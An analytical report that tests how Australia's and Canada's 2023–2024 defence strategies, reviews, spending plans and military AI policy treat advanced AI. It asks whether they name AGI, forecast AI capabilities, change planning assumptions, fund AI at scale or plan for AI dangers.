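# Advanced AI in the defence strategies of Australia, Canada, Japan and France, 2023 to 2026

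## Defence strategy papers and two ways they can treat AI

In a defence strategy paper, a government sets out the threats it expects, the armed forces it wants to meet them, and roughly what it will spend. These papers usually cover about ten years, since a warship or combat aircraft can easily take that long to enter service after the decision to acquire it. Australia, Canada, Japan and France all issued such papers between 2023 and 2026, while AI systems were improving very quickly. Governments could treat AI as one more tool for their existing forces, or as something that might disrupt the plan itself.

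Much of the reasoning in a defence strategy paper depends on planning assumptions, the beliefs about threats, time or resources that officials use to design a force. Britain between the wars is the standard cautionary case. In 1919 the Cabinet told the armed services to budget as if the empire would fight no great war for ten years, and ministers kept that assumption until 1932, which helped hold down military spending for over a decade. Planners today worry about warning time, which is how long an adversary would need to launch a major attack once others have established that it intends to. A government that expects ten years' warning can keep a small force and plan to expand it, while one that expects none has to buy what it can get now.

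### Kinds of paper

A strategy commits the government that signs it. Ministers appoint outsiders, often retired officers or former politicians, to carry out an independent review, and can then accept, amend or shelve their advice. The review doesn't commit the government until ministers accept it. A spending programme lists projects and sums, and where it disagrees with the strategy it is usually the better guide to what ministers believe. A departmental AI policy is narrower. It tells a ministry's own staff how to adopt AI (data, hiring, ethics, procurement) and takes the threats and the shape of the forces as given. An AI policy can therefore be expected to leave out the balance of power, but the same omission in a strategy is more significant.

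Governments keep war plans, intelligence judgements and the weak points of their own forces in classified versions of their strategy papers. Advisory bodies also keep some material classified. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, explained in the covering letter to its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) that it puts what it learns in briefings either in the public report or, where appropriate, in a classified annex. If a public paper omits a topic, that is only weak evidence that the government's planners haven't considered it.

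### What the AI terms mean

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as picking ships out of satellite images or predicting when an engine part will fail. Generative AI produces text, images or code. Large language models, the best-known kind, generate text by predicting the next word or piece of a word from patterns in vast amounts of data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to change every few months.

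Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines it as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) used a much stricter definition.

Translation can also obscure which kind of AI a paper means. Luong (2026, p. 3) points out in *Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper, that translators often render 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence", though Chinese officials use the term for broadly capable AI, emphasising industrial uses and not claiming that it equals human intelligence. Japanese has a similar problem, because *han'yō* ("general-purpose") appears in phrases for both AGI and ordinary multi-purpose models. In French, *IA générative* (generative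 AI) and *IA générale* (general AI) look similar but mean different things.

When the first of the papers took shape in early 2023, a writer could know the idea of AGI well but have only a few weeks' experience of a machine that made it look near. AlphaGo, a Google system, had beaten China's top player of the board game Go in May 2017, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment", according to USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its 2024 report. In 2018, OpenAI had published a charter with AGI as its stated purpose. It released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and millions of people found that a chatbot could write fluent prose and simple code while making confident mistakes. GPT-4, a clearly stronger model, came out only in March 2023.

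### Enabler or discontinuity

On the enabler reading, AI makes existing forces faster, cheaper or more accurate without changing what they are for. Chinese military purchases offer some support for this reading. The USCC chapter (page 200) draws on a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020. Of these, 119 appeared to concern AI directly. Autonomous vehicles made up 38 percent of the 119, intelligence and surveillance 17 percent, maintenance and logistics 16 percent, and command and control 4 percent, all things armies already did. The sample is small, unclassified and older than ChatGPT, as the Commission warned. More recent testimony is also consistent with the enabler reading. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the US House of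 Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to put AI to practical use.

CNAS makes a more general argument for the enabler view, even while assuming that AGI arrives. A state that builds AGI still has to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it may sometimes fail.

A strategic discontinuity is a change large and sudden enough to upset the balance of power or the assumptions behind a defence plan. If AI can do most intellectual work, it can do much of the work of designing weapons, breaking into networks and improving AI, so even a fairly short lead could bring a large advantage. CNAS lists five routes by which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, control over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over the AI, and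 downstream political effects. Its analysts add that the arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe. That would be a problem for defence planners, who would have no warning time.

The two readings differ on how fast the change will come and how readily a technical lead turns into power. A government can write a sensible defence plan without settling either question. Planners routinely spend money preparing for wars they think unlikely, and a government could buy AI-guided drones as ordinary tools while also hedging against a rival's breakthrough. The thing to check in a paper is therefore whether it includes any preparation for such a breakthrough, even if it treats one as a remote possibility.

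### The five tests

*Does general AI appear by name?* "AGI", "superintelligence" or a plain description of machines that match people across the board is a pass. "Generative AI" and "advanced AI" are not. A US law supplies a clean example. In section 1535 of the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which the archive AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces, Congress told the Pentagon to form a committee of its most senior officials and officers and prepare policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". (Congress left AGI out of the section's definitions, so the committee has to decide what it is preparing for.)

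To pass the test for dated forecasts, a paper must give a year, a range of years or a time horizon for an AI capability it expects. A deadline for a new data platform doesn't count, because it schedules a project rather than forecasting progress in AI. Section 1535 narrowly fails. Congress ordered forecasts "across multiple time horizons" and a report by 31 January 2027, with a public version, but gave no forecast of its own.

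*Does a core planning assumption change because of AI?* A paper passes this test only if AI is the reason for the change. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) warns on page 10 that the United States and its allies can no longer assume they will have ample time to prepare for a crisis over Taiwan. This rejects a planning assumption about warning time, but the report fails the test because its reasons are Chinese exercises near the island and new equipment for an amphibious attack. It would have passed if it had said, for example, that AI will let a rival develop weapons in half the time, or that submarines can no longer reliably hide from AI-assisted sensors.

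A country meets the spending test if it moves money into AI on the scale of its own main defence programmes, such as submarines, frigates, fighters or the nuclear deterrent. An AI office with a budget in the tens of millions fails this test if the submarine programme costs tens of billions. Private AI spending would be an unfair yardstick because no defence ministry in the four countries could approach it. Luong cites an estimate of at least $350 billion in capital spending by four American companies in 2025 alone. AI within a drone or missile programme counts only where officials put a figure on the AI part.

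*Is there a plan for AI as a danger in itself, or for a rival's sudden lead?* Rules that keep a human in charge of weapons are worth having, but they don't count as such a plan because they govern a military's own use of AI. CNAS describes measures that would count, such as tracking the inputs to AGI, rehearsing when and how to stop China from developing it, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The study of adversaries' pursuit of AGI that Congress ordered in section 1535 also counts. That section is unusual within its act, as Lawfare, a legal affairs site, notes that many of the other AI provisions concern present capabilities.

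Counting words would be a quicker way to classify the papers, but it would produce errors in both directions. Defence ministries routinely use words like "revolution" and "transformation". The section on AI in the USCC chapter is headed "A Revolutionary Technology with Significant Military Implications" (page 180), but the military uses it describes on pages 200 to 203 are faster sorting of imagery, decision aids for commanders, and better target recognition. Some of these could matter a lot in a war over Taiwan, but the section still treats AI as an enabler rather than a discontinuity. The same 2024 report hardly mentions AGI, yet it contains a proposal as far from incremental as any.

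### A worked example: the "Manhattan Project-like" programme

On 19 November 2024 the USCC sent Congress 32 recommendations. The first of the ten it ranked most important (page 10) asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The USCC does not make US policy, and nobody in government had to act on its advice. The web page for its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) describes it as a legislative-branch body, created in October 2000, that investigates, reports and recommends.

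The recommendation mentions general AI by name, so it passes the naming test, but the definition is muddled. The commissioners described AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The journalist Garrison Lovely asked in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* whether AGI was meant to equal humans or surpass them, and observed that it is unclear what achieving the goal would mean. His objection is reasonable, because a programme that ends at human level is different from one that ends far above it.

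The commissioners asked for work "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", but they gave no deadline for the project and no year by which they expected AGI.

The text of the recommendation doesn't change any planning assumptions either, but one of its sponsors came close to doing so in conversation. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had urged colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. A defence strategy that adopted this view, with consequences for the forces, would be changing its assumption about warning time.

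The money test is harder to judge. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracting authority and "associated funding" for AI, cloud and data centre companies, but they named no sum. Their most concrete request was for a "DX Rating" on items in the AI supply chain, which would give those items the priority of a top-rank programme. DX is the higher of two priority ratings in American defence procurement, and suppliers must fill a DX order before any other. Without a figure or an appropriation, the proposal is still only a request for large-scale funding, and a national paper with the same wording would not pass the test.

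The proposal perhaps earns half a pass on danger. It warns throughout of a Chinese lead, and its only remedy is to win. It has no plan for coming second or for an AI that escapes control. When Axios raised loss of control, Kuiken answered that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront, and that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government.

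There was little evidence for the race itself. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but Lovely found AGI mentioned in the 793-page report only in the passages that recommend the American programme. Classified briefings may have contained more evidence. But almost two years later, CNAS judged that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

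The Commission's proposal, named after the Manhattan Project, clearly passes only one of the five tests. That is a reason to read the results as a profile rather than add them up. The Commission plainly saw AI as a discontinuity but did little of the planning which that belief implies. A ministry might do the reverse and prepare for a shock that its strategy paper never names.

In 2025, a proposal for a new federal body for economic statecraft replaced the idea at the top of the Commission's list, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commissioners made 30 recommendations in the 2026 edition, published on 18 November. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) highlights those on AI, chips and data security.

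### The papers, in order

The four governments produced these papers, and France also set up an agency:

- April 2023: Australia, *Defence Strategic Review* (public version of an independent review)
- April 2024: Australia, *National Defence Strategy*, with a spending programme
- April 2024: Canada, *Our North, Strong and Free* (defence policy), and in the same year a military AI strategy
- May 2024: France, the ministerial agency for defence AI, known as AMIAD
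- July 2024: Japan, the Ministry of Defense's basic policy on the use of AI
- July 2025: France, *Revue nationale stratégique* (national strategic review)
- 2026: Australia, a second *National Defence Strategy*

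## Australia's 2023 review and 2024 strategy

In August 2022 Australia's new Labor government commissioned a review of the country's armed forces from Stephen Smith, a former defence minister, and Angus Houston, a retired air chief marshal who had commanded the Australian Defence Force. They reported on 14 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release and a month before GPT-4's. In April the government published a shorter version, the Department of Defence's *Defence Strategic Review* (2023), along with its response. It accepted every public recommendation, some only in principle, so most of the advice became policy.

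Smith and Houston warned in their foreword (p. 11) that the public version was "necessarily qualitatively different" from the one they had handed over, because many of their judgements and recommendations were classified. They may have written more about AI in the classified version. Warning time is the main argument they were prepared to make publicly.

### The end of the ten-year warning

For decades after the Second World War, Australian planners assumed they would have ten years' warning of a major attack (para 1.13). Australia was far from any serious enemy, and few nearby countries could send forces that far. A rival would have needed years to build a fleet capable of invasion, and the shipbuilding would have been hard to hide. Australia could therefore make do with a small force that had a little of each military capability.

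Smith and Houston gave several reasons why this no longer held (paras 1.14 and 1.15). Economic growth had paid for modern forces across the region, and more countries could now strike at long range. Precision missiles had spread so widely that the reviewers wrote of a "missile age". Distance also offers no protection against cyber attack. They still thought an invasion of the continent a remote possibility, but a hostile state could coerce Australia without one, for instance by threatening its shipping. A state that already has the missiles and hackers does not need to build up its forces first, so the warning is shorter and depends on others noticing that it has decided to use them.

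Part of the change in warning time comes from considering a different kind of threat. The definition in para 1.12 concerns a major conventional attack, while much of the reasoning that follows concerns coercion. This is reasonable, since a country that imports most of its fuel could suffer badly without being invaded. But AI could affect the two threats differently. An AI that sped up weapons design would shorten a rival's preparations for a major attack, while one that found software flaws would make coercion easier almost at once. The public review contains neither argument.

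The reviewers wrote that rivals were rapidly turning "emerging and disruptive technologies" into military capability (paras 1.14 and 2.5). They may have had AI in mind, but they named no technology in either paragraph. The timing also suggests that AI was not the reason for dropping the ten-year assumption. As the reviewers acknowledge in para 1.16, the previous government had already dropped it in the 2020 *Defence Strategic Update*, which came out more than two years before ChatGPT.

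Smith and Houston followed through on the change. They found that the forces' readiness was still based on the old ten-year figure (para 10.34). They proposed replacing it with three planning periods: 2023 to 2025 for urgent fixes to the existing force, 2026 to 2030 for faster purchases, and 2031 onwards for a force still to be designed. Many of their recommendations follow from this timetable. They wanted larger missile stocks, hardened air bases in the north and more secure fuel supplies. They cut a planned order for infantry fighting vehicles from 450 to 129 and cancelled a second regiment of self-propelled howitzers, partly to pay for longer-range rocket launchers.

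Urgency of this kind tends to discourage long-term technology projects. In the procurement chapter, the reviewers asked for "incremental upgrades through the life of a capability" in preference to longer-term solutions (para 12.6), and they criticised a missile defence project for pursuing a near-perfect solution at an unaffordable cost (para 8.79). AI would fit this approach as a series of software updates. A less noticed recommendation, for open architecture in hardware and software (para 8.55), might do more for military AI than anything the reviewers wrote about AI directly. It could make such updates much easier, because engineers can add new software to an open system without rebuilding it.

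### Asymmetric advantage, and AI's one mention

The 2023 Defence Strategic Review opens Chapter 9, on technology, by stating that technology "will shape the changing balance of power" (para 9.1). That is close to the definition of a strategic discontinuity, so a reader might expect the chapter to explain which technologies could change the balance and how soon.

Since the 1960s Australia had relied on a regional edge in technology, largely through its alliance with the United States, so that a small force could outmatch any likely opponent nearby (para 9.2). With China and others modernising, Smith and Houston judged that a broad edge was "no longer feasible" (para 9.3). They said Australia should seek parity or better in a few critical technologies and asymmetric advantage elsewhere. They defined asymmetric advantage as using weapons, tactics or strategies unlike an opponent's to get around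 its strengths, so that it loses disproportionate time, space or material. Sea mines are a traditional example, since clearing them costs an enemy far more than laying them costs the defender.

It isn't clear which side AI would favour in such a contest. Cheap drones that find their own targets could help a middle power against a larger navy. But the most capable models need enormous computing power, which gives the biggest spenders an advantage, and Australia isn't one of them. The public chapter leaves open whether AI would be a source of asymmetric advantage for Australia or for China, which a planner who expected AI to matter a great deal would want to know.

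The 2023 Defence Strategic Review mentions AI once, in para 9.5, which lists "artificial intelligence, hypersonics and maritime domain awareness" as areas in which Australia would develop capabilities with its allies. Hypersonic missiles are a class of weapon and maritime domain awareness (knowing what is happening at sea) is a task, while AI is a general method that could contribute to both. The list treats AI as one more product for a joint programme to deliver, so this mention belongs with the enabler view.

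That is the only mention of AI in the public document, and the government's response (pp. 103–110) contains none. In the response, the government promises to prioritise "new technology and asymmetric advantage" but names no technology. Two further paragraphs concern autonomous systems. Para 8.41 lists them among the air force's means of air defence, and para 8.45 recommends working with the United States to develop the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside piloted ones. The Ghost Bat is attractive because it costs less than a piloted aircraft and the air force can replace it quickly. These are also enabler uses. Climate change, by comparison, has its own chapter with three recommendations, so the reviewers were willing to give space to dangers outside the usual military ones.

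### What AUKUS did with AI

The joint programme in para 9.5 is part of AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia will acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced military technology and is meant to let the three countries share research, remove barriers to technology transfer and build systems together.

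Pillar II began with little money. The Defence Strategic Review listed A$1.9 billion for it over a decade (para 13.4), among more than A$42 billion of measures that the previous government had announced without increasing the defence budget. The same list included A$32.2 billion for guided weapons and explosives. The review recommended that the government speed up "selected critical technology areas" within Pillar II and put one senior person in charge. Ministers agreed to both but didn't say publicly whether AI was among the selected areas.

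The first AUKUS trial of AI took place that same month, April 2023, at Upavon in southern England. According to the British defence ministry, which announced it in May, the three countries put AI models into a mixed group of drones that searched for military vehicles on the ground and tracked them in real time. Engineers retrained the models during the flight, and the countries exchanged models. Late in 2023 the partners held another trial, in Australia, sending robotic ground vehicles on missions while a test team attacked them with jamming, lasers and satellite navigation interference. In December the three defence ministers announced plans to run shared AI algorithms on P-8A patrol aircraft to process sound from sonobuoys, the floating microphones that crews drop to listen for submarines.

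All this is narrow AI used for familiar military work. Even complete success would give Australia a better way to find tanks and submarines without changing the job of its forces. The retraining in flight is the most interesting part, because if an enemy changes its camouflage, a force that can update its software within hours has an advantage over one that needs months. Allies who share models can also learn from each other's encounters. But a demonstration on a training range is weak evidence that this would work in a war, when the enemy would be trying to corrupt the data as well as hide from the drones.

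### The Accelerator

The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator was the government's other main route for new technology, meant to turn promising ideas from companies and universities into equipment the forces can use. Smith and Houston called it the "missing link" between the department and innovative firms other than the big contractors, and thought it had to be an "unencumbered entity outside of Defence" (para 9.9). They left that requirement out of their formal recommendations, so the government's response didn't have to address it. Ministers set up the Accelerator inside the department in July 2023.

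By April 2024 it had three programmes. The Department of Defence's *National Defence Strategy* (2024, para 9.7) describes the first, "Missions", as projects of about three years that officials drop if the technology no longer looks viable or affordable. The second, an incubation programme, pays for short, cheap tests of new or commercial products. The third funds long research partnerships on emerging and disruptive technologies, and would best suit radical AI work.

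None of the three has AI as its stated subject. Part of the Accelerator's role is to support projects from Pillar II (para 9.8), which could include AI. Its choice of first mission is the clearest sign of its priorities. According to Naval News' *Maritime capabilities take lion's share of Australia's future defence investment*, "Mission 0" was Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine from Anduril Australia for long-range surveillance and strike. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so such a vessel has to make many decisions without human help, which makes autonomy central to its design. The navy would use it alongside crewed submarines for much the same work, at less risk and lower cost.

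### The 2024 strategy and its forecast

The government released the strategy on 17 April 2024. In a speech that day, published as the Department of Defence's *Launch of the National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program* (2024), the defence minister, Richard Marles, called it "an evolution" of the review. In the strategy, the government repeated that the ten-year warning was gone (para 1.5) and adopted the reviewers' "strategy of denial", which aims to convince an adversary that it could not achieve its goals by force without unacceptable losses.

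The strategic assessment has a section on "Technological advancement and disruption" (paras 1.26 to 1.31). It opens by stating that technology has "already overturned one of Australia's long-standing advantages – geography". The reasons given include long-range missiles, space and cyber attacks and disinformation, as well as some that aren't technologies, such as the erosion of global rules. The government then describes China's forces as improving at a pace not seen for nearly a century. The examples in para 1.28 are nuclear weapons, missiles, warships and submarines, and para 1.29 covers space and cyber. The government doesn't name AI anywhere in the section, although by then it had had more than a year to watch the new models.

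In paragraph 1.30 the government predicts that "the greatest gains in military effectiveness in the coming decade" will come from better integration of existing and emerging technologies. It adds that institutional changes, such as greater industrial capacity and forces that adapt quickly, will be critical, and it cites Ukraine's experience in support. This forecast has large consequences for how a government would think about AI.

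The forecast has good historical support. In May 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many of them had thicker armour. But German crews had radios, and their commanders knew how to use tanks together with aircraft and infantry. Ukraine has often combined commercial drones, satellite links and software to similar effect, though none of them are secret or especially new. If this pattern holds for AI, having the best model won't be enough, and the advantage will go to armed forces with clean data, working networks and officers who trust the output to the right degree. A country like Australia that can't build frontier AI could then do well by quickly adopting AI built elsewhere.

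The atomic bomb is a reason to doubt the government's forecast. It had to be integrated with an aircraft, a crew and a target list, but the gain in 1945 came from the bomb itself. The forecast in effect assumes that no comparable technology will arrive before about 2034. Because "existing and emerging" covers nearly every technology worth discussing, the forecast is mostly about what limits technologies, which the government takes to be organisation, and not about which ones matter.

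If read loosely, the forecast would be almost impossible to refute, because someone has to connect any military AI to something, and a defender of the forecast could credit any gain to that connection. A fairer test is to keep the organisation the same and change only the model. For example, a cyber unit with the same people and procedures might replace last year's AI with this year's and suddenly be able to break into networks it never could before. If new models kept producing gains that large, and the gains exceeded what years of reform had delivered, the forecast would be wrong. It would also be wrong if a poorly organised force with a much better AI repeatedly beat a well-organised one, or if AI produced a weapon or sensor that made a major class of equipment obsolete. Slow, uneven gains that went mainly to the forces with the best data and training would support the forecast.

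In Chapter 9 of the strategy, the government likewise wants research to produce usable equipment "at the earliest opportunity" and is seeking ways to adopt proven technologies at scale (para 9.2). It names six priorities for defence science: hypersonics, directed energy, trusted autonomy, quantum technology, information warfare and long-range fires (para 9.4), a list it has since changed. Trusted autonomy, meaning machines that commanders can rely on to act without constant supervision, comes closest to AI. The strategy mentions AI by name only once, in para 9.11, which gives "artificial intelligence and autonomy" as one of six immediate priorities for Pillar II, in alphabetical order. Smith and Houston's report, submitted fourteen months earlier, had also mentioned AI once, in a sentence about the same programme.

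### The money

The Department of Defence released a ten-year spending plan, the *2024 Integrated Investment Program* (2024), alongside the strategy. It allocates A$330 billion to equipment, infrastructure and related support between mid-2024 and mid-2034. AI appears in it twice, first in another list of Pillar II subjects (para 1.39) and then in a discussion of office and military data systems (para 14.12). There, the department expects AI and machine learning to let staff process and distribute more data faster, which is a clear example of the enabler view. Machine learning also appears in para 6.7, as a way for the country's signals intelligence agency to cope with growing volumes of data.

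None of the plan's tables has a line for AI. The closest items are listed below, alongside submarines and missiles. "Approved" means the government had already settled the budget and scope. The rest of the money is provisional.

| Item | Planned over ten years (A$) | Approved by 2024 (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered submarines and infrastructure | 53–63 billion | 13 billion |
| Targeting and long-range strike | 28–35 billion | 9.5 billion |
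| Guided weapons and explosives | 16–21 billion | 820 million |
| Enterprise data and computing | 8.5–11 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Subsea warfare and uncrewed maritime systems | 5.2–7.2 billion | 170 million |
| Uncrewed air systems | 4.3–5.3 billion | 280 million |
| The Accelerator | 3.6–3.8 billion | 3.1 billion |

The Accelerator receives about 1 percent of the programme's funding, or roughly one dollar for every sixteen allocated to the submarines, and AI is at most one of the areas it covers. The two uncrewed lines and the army's small drones together total between A$10 billion and A$13 billion, around a fifth of the submarine budget. Most of that money pays for hulls, airframes, engines and sensors, and the maritime line includes undersea equipment that may contain no AI. The total also can't simply be added to the Accelerator's funding, because Naval News reports that Ghost Shark,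 an Accelerator mission, will draw on the maritime money. At the time of publication, the government had approved less than 7 percent of the planned spending on each uncrewed line.

Other budget lines may also include AI. The A$1.7–2.2 billion for science and technology infrastructure covers high-performance computers (para 14.10), and the A$5.6–7.6 billion for a targeting network could plausibly include software that recognises objects in images. Nobody outside the department can say how much of either is AI. Marcus Hellyer, who writes for the consultancy Strategic Analysis Australia, complained more generally in *The 2024 Defence investment plan's key changes* (2024) that the plan lacked useful detail. He also saw the start of "disturbing consequences" for everything other than the nuclear submarines and the Hunter frigates. If he is right, new technologies will have to compete for the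 money left after those programs are funded, and AI is badly placed to do so because it has no budget line of its own.

AI could also affect the case for buying the submarines, which rests heavily on stealth. They are harder to detect than conventional boats and can stay at sea longer (para 2.2). The department acknowledges that the region's undersea surveillance is improving, and takes this as a reason to buy stealthier submarines (para 2.1). That may well be right, because the sea is noisy and a quiet boat is very hard to find. But AUKUS's plan for the P-8A is to use AI to pick submarines out of that noise, and China can work on the same problem. The first Australian-built boat is due in the early 2040s and should serve for decades. A planner who took rapid progress in AI seriously would want at least a public statement of how much detection would have to improve before the purchase stopped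 making sense, but the spending plan doesn't include one.

### Both papers against the five tests

Neither the 2023 Defence Strategic Review nor the 2024 National Defence Strategy names or describes artificial general intelligence (AGI). The omission is more understandable in the review, which was finished before GPT-4 came out. When the government published the strategy in April 2024, several leading laboratories were openly trying to build AGI.

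The review contains no dated forecasts of AI, since its planning periods apply to forces and purchases. Paragraph 1.30 of the strategy comes closer because it covers a definite decade, but it predicts where military gains will come from. It doesn't show what the government expected AI to be able to do by 2030, or whether it expected anything in particular.

The 2023 review and the 2024 strategy both begin from the loss of a core planning assumption about warning time. In paragraph 1.26 of the strategy, the government also blames technology for the loss of the protection that geography long gave Australia. Australian officials are therefore clearly willing to change a plan because of technology, but the technologies they had in mind were missiles, cyber weapons and spacecraft, and they made the decision on warning time before the current wave of AI. Both papers fail this test because neither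 gives AI as a reason for changing a planning assumption.

The 2023 review and 2024 strategy also fail the spending test. The review gives no figure for AI, and its A$1.9 billion for Pillar II had to cover several technologies. In the strategy's accompanying investment programme, the largest sums clearly connected to AI are for drones, and officials did not give a separate cost for the drones' AI.

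Neither paper contains a plan for dangers from AI or for a rival's sudden lead in it. The spending programme commits the department to legal reviews of all new weapons (para 1.42), but these govern Australia's own conduct. Two more general provisions might help in a surprise. The government wants its intelligence and surveillance to track what potential adversaries intend and can do, so as to "provide warning time" (para 4.12 of the strategy), and analysts could apply that to a foreign AI programme if ministers told them to. The government also undertook to revise the strategy and the spending programme every two years, partly to take account of advances in technology. Two years is a long time in AI, but much shorter than the gaps between Australia's old white papers. Ministers also had room to change course, because they had approved only A$92 billion of the A$330–420 billion in planned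 projects. The submarines would be among the hardest items to revisit, because Australia has tied them to the shipyards and navies of two allies.

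## Canada's 2024 defence policy and military AI strategy

Canada published two papers in the weeks before Australia released its 2024 strategy. The first, on 7 March 2024, was a plan for adopting AI across the defence department and the armed forces. The second, in April, was a new defence policy, the Department of National Defence's *Our North, Strong and Free* (2024). Officials wrote the AI plan to support the previous policy, from 2017, and the new policy doesn't mention the plan.

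Canada's 2024 defence policy mentions AI by name on nine pages, whereas the Australian review and strategy each mention it once.

### Technology and the other two trends

Ministers built the policy around three trends (pp. vii and 3). Climate change is opening up the Arctic, autocracies are challenging the international order, and "new and disruptive technologies" are changing how countries fight. Ministers call asserting sovereignty in the Arctic their "most urgent and important task" (p. viii). The discussion of technology is about two pages long and begins by explaining that climate change and rivalry shape Canada's security, while technology has "sped up the impact of these shifts" (p. 9).

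For the Arctic, the government gave a dated forecast, worked out what it meant for the forces and bought equipment to match, but it did nothing comparable for AI. The Arctic is warming at four times the global average, and by 2050 the Arctic Ocean could be the most efficient shipping route between Europe and East Asia (p. 4). More foreign ships and aircraft will then come near Canada, so the forces need to see further and reach the north faster. Ministers therefore ordered underwater sensors, early warning aircraft, a satellite ground station and supply hubs.

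The policy's strongest statement about AI is on page 9: "AI will fundamentally transform conventional military warfare and competition below the threshold of conflict." It says that "in the near future", readily available tools will help governments and other groups automate disinformation, hacking and espionage on a large scale. It also says AI will speed up decisions, recognise targets and control autonomous systems. Nearly all of these are existing activities done faster or more cheaply, so despite the word "transform", the policy takes the enabler view of AI.

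Ministers raised the possibility that groups other than governments could acquire hacking skills that only states used to have, but they did not estimate how soon this might happen or how many such groups to expect. If a criminal gang can buy those skills, Canada has many more potential attackers, and that could upset a defence plan even if no single attack is new.

The policy lists AI among eight Chinese military priorities, between cyber and polar capabilities (p. 8). Ministers added that China was adopting new technology faster, and that deterrence would depend on Canada and its allies integrating such technology more quickly than their adversaries (p. 10). This claim is similar to the Australian forecast about integration and is open to the same doubts.

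The policy also leaves open how cheap drones affect the case for tanks. It notes on page 10 that drones costing a few hundred dollars have destroyed equipment worth millions. On page 28, it says that tanks "continue to have a decisive effect on the modern battlefield" and promises to look at upgrading or replacing Canada's. Both statements can be true, because armies have kept using tanks through several generations of cheap anti-tank weapons. But the policy doesn't say how much better drones would have to get before the government changed its mind.

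In 2017 the government set eight core missions for the armed forces, from defending Canada to search and rescue, and it now describes them as "necessary and unchanged" (p. 1). Keeping the same missions fits the view of AI as an enabler.

### What the new money buys

The government promised C$8.1 billion in new money over five years and C$73 billion over twenty. The funding annex (pp. 30–31) divides this money into 17 lines.

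| Item | First five years (C$ million) | Twenty years (C$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical helicopters | 17 | 18,383 |
| Defence infrastructure | 942 | 10,218 |
| Sustaining naval vessels | 1,926 | 9,941 |
| Ammunition supply and production | 1,762 | 9,461 |
| Sustaining military equipment | 1,441 | 8,962 |
| Worldwide satellite communications | 51 | 5,519 |
| Intelligence and cyber operations | 917 | 2,832 |
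| Long-range missiles for the army | 401 | 2,668 |
| Civilian staff | 150 | 1,827 |
| Maritime sensors | 17 | 1,395 |
| Electronic health records | 281 | 497 |
| Airborne early warning aircraft | 23 | 307 |
| Military housing | 7 | 295 |
| Satellite ground station | 23 | 222 |
| Northern support hubs | 18 | 218 |
| NATO Innovation Fund | 53 | 107 |
| Childcare | 100 | 100 |

Officials spread the cost of each purchase over its useful life, so little of the helicopters' cost appears in the first five years. More than half of the twenty-year total goes to infrastructure, maintenance and ammunition. These purchases are sensible for a force that has trouble keeping its ships and vehicles running, but readers can learn little from them about the future of war.

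None of the policy's funding lines is specifically for AI. The closest is for the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups and lists AI first among its technologies (p. 21). Canada is contributing to the fund over twenty years. The intelligence and cyber line may well include some AI, but the policy gives no breakdown. The policy also promises more "artificial intelligence-driven data management tools" (p. 22) but has no funding line for them. Drones have no line either, because the policy commits only to "explore options" for acquiring them (p. 28).

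The policy's clearest funding for AI comes from an older plan. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, the government announced C$38.6 billion over twenty years for NORAD, the joint command through which Canada and the United States watch for air and missile attacks. Of this, C$4.13 billion is for command and control, including a cloud-based system with machine learning (p. 34). That sum also covers radios, Arctic satellite links and a new operations centre. The plan's separate research programme includes "cyber and artificial intelligence" among its nine priorities (p. 35), but no funding figure is given for it.

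### The military's own AI strategy

The Department of National Defence's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is, despite its title, a departmental AI policy. Its central promise is that the department and the armed forces will be "AI-enabled" by 2030 (p. 1). Bill Matthews, then the department's most senior civil servant, and General Wayne Eyre, then the forces' most senior officer, announced it in *DM/CDS Message* (Matthews and Eyre, 2024). They named three priorities that AI would serve: rebuilding the armed forces, developing new capabilities and staying able to work with allies.

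Officials define AI as a computer's ability to do what usually takes a human mind, and give "reasoning, learning, and self-improvement" as examples (p. 4). It is surprising that they include self-improvement, though they may have meant only that a program gets better with more data. The possibility of an AI that could redesign itself is a large part of the argument that AI could cause a strategic discontinuity, but later on the same page the department rules out the systems most likely to redesign themselves.

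Canada's military AI strategy explains in three sentences why it excludes general AI, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human. It states that even the most advanced AI is narrow and that experts disagree about when, or whether, anyone will build general AI, which is "therefore outside the scope of this Strategy". This is reasonable in a plan for adopting software, since no department can buy something that doesn't exist, but it would be a poor reason to ignore general AI in defence planning. Planners prepare for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan even though experts disagree about whether it will happen.

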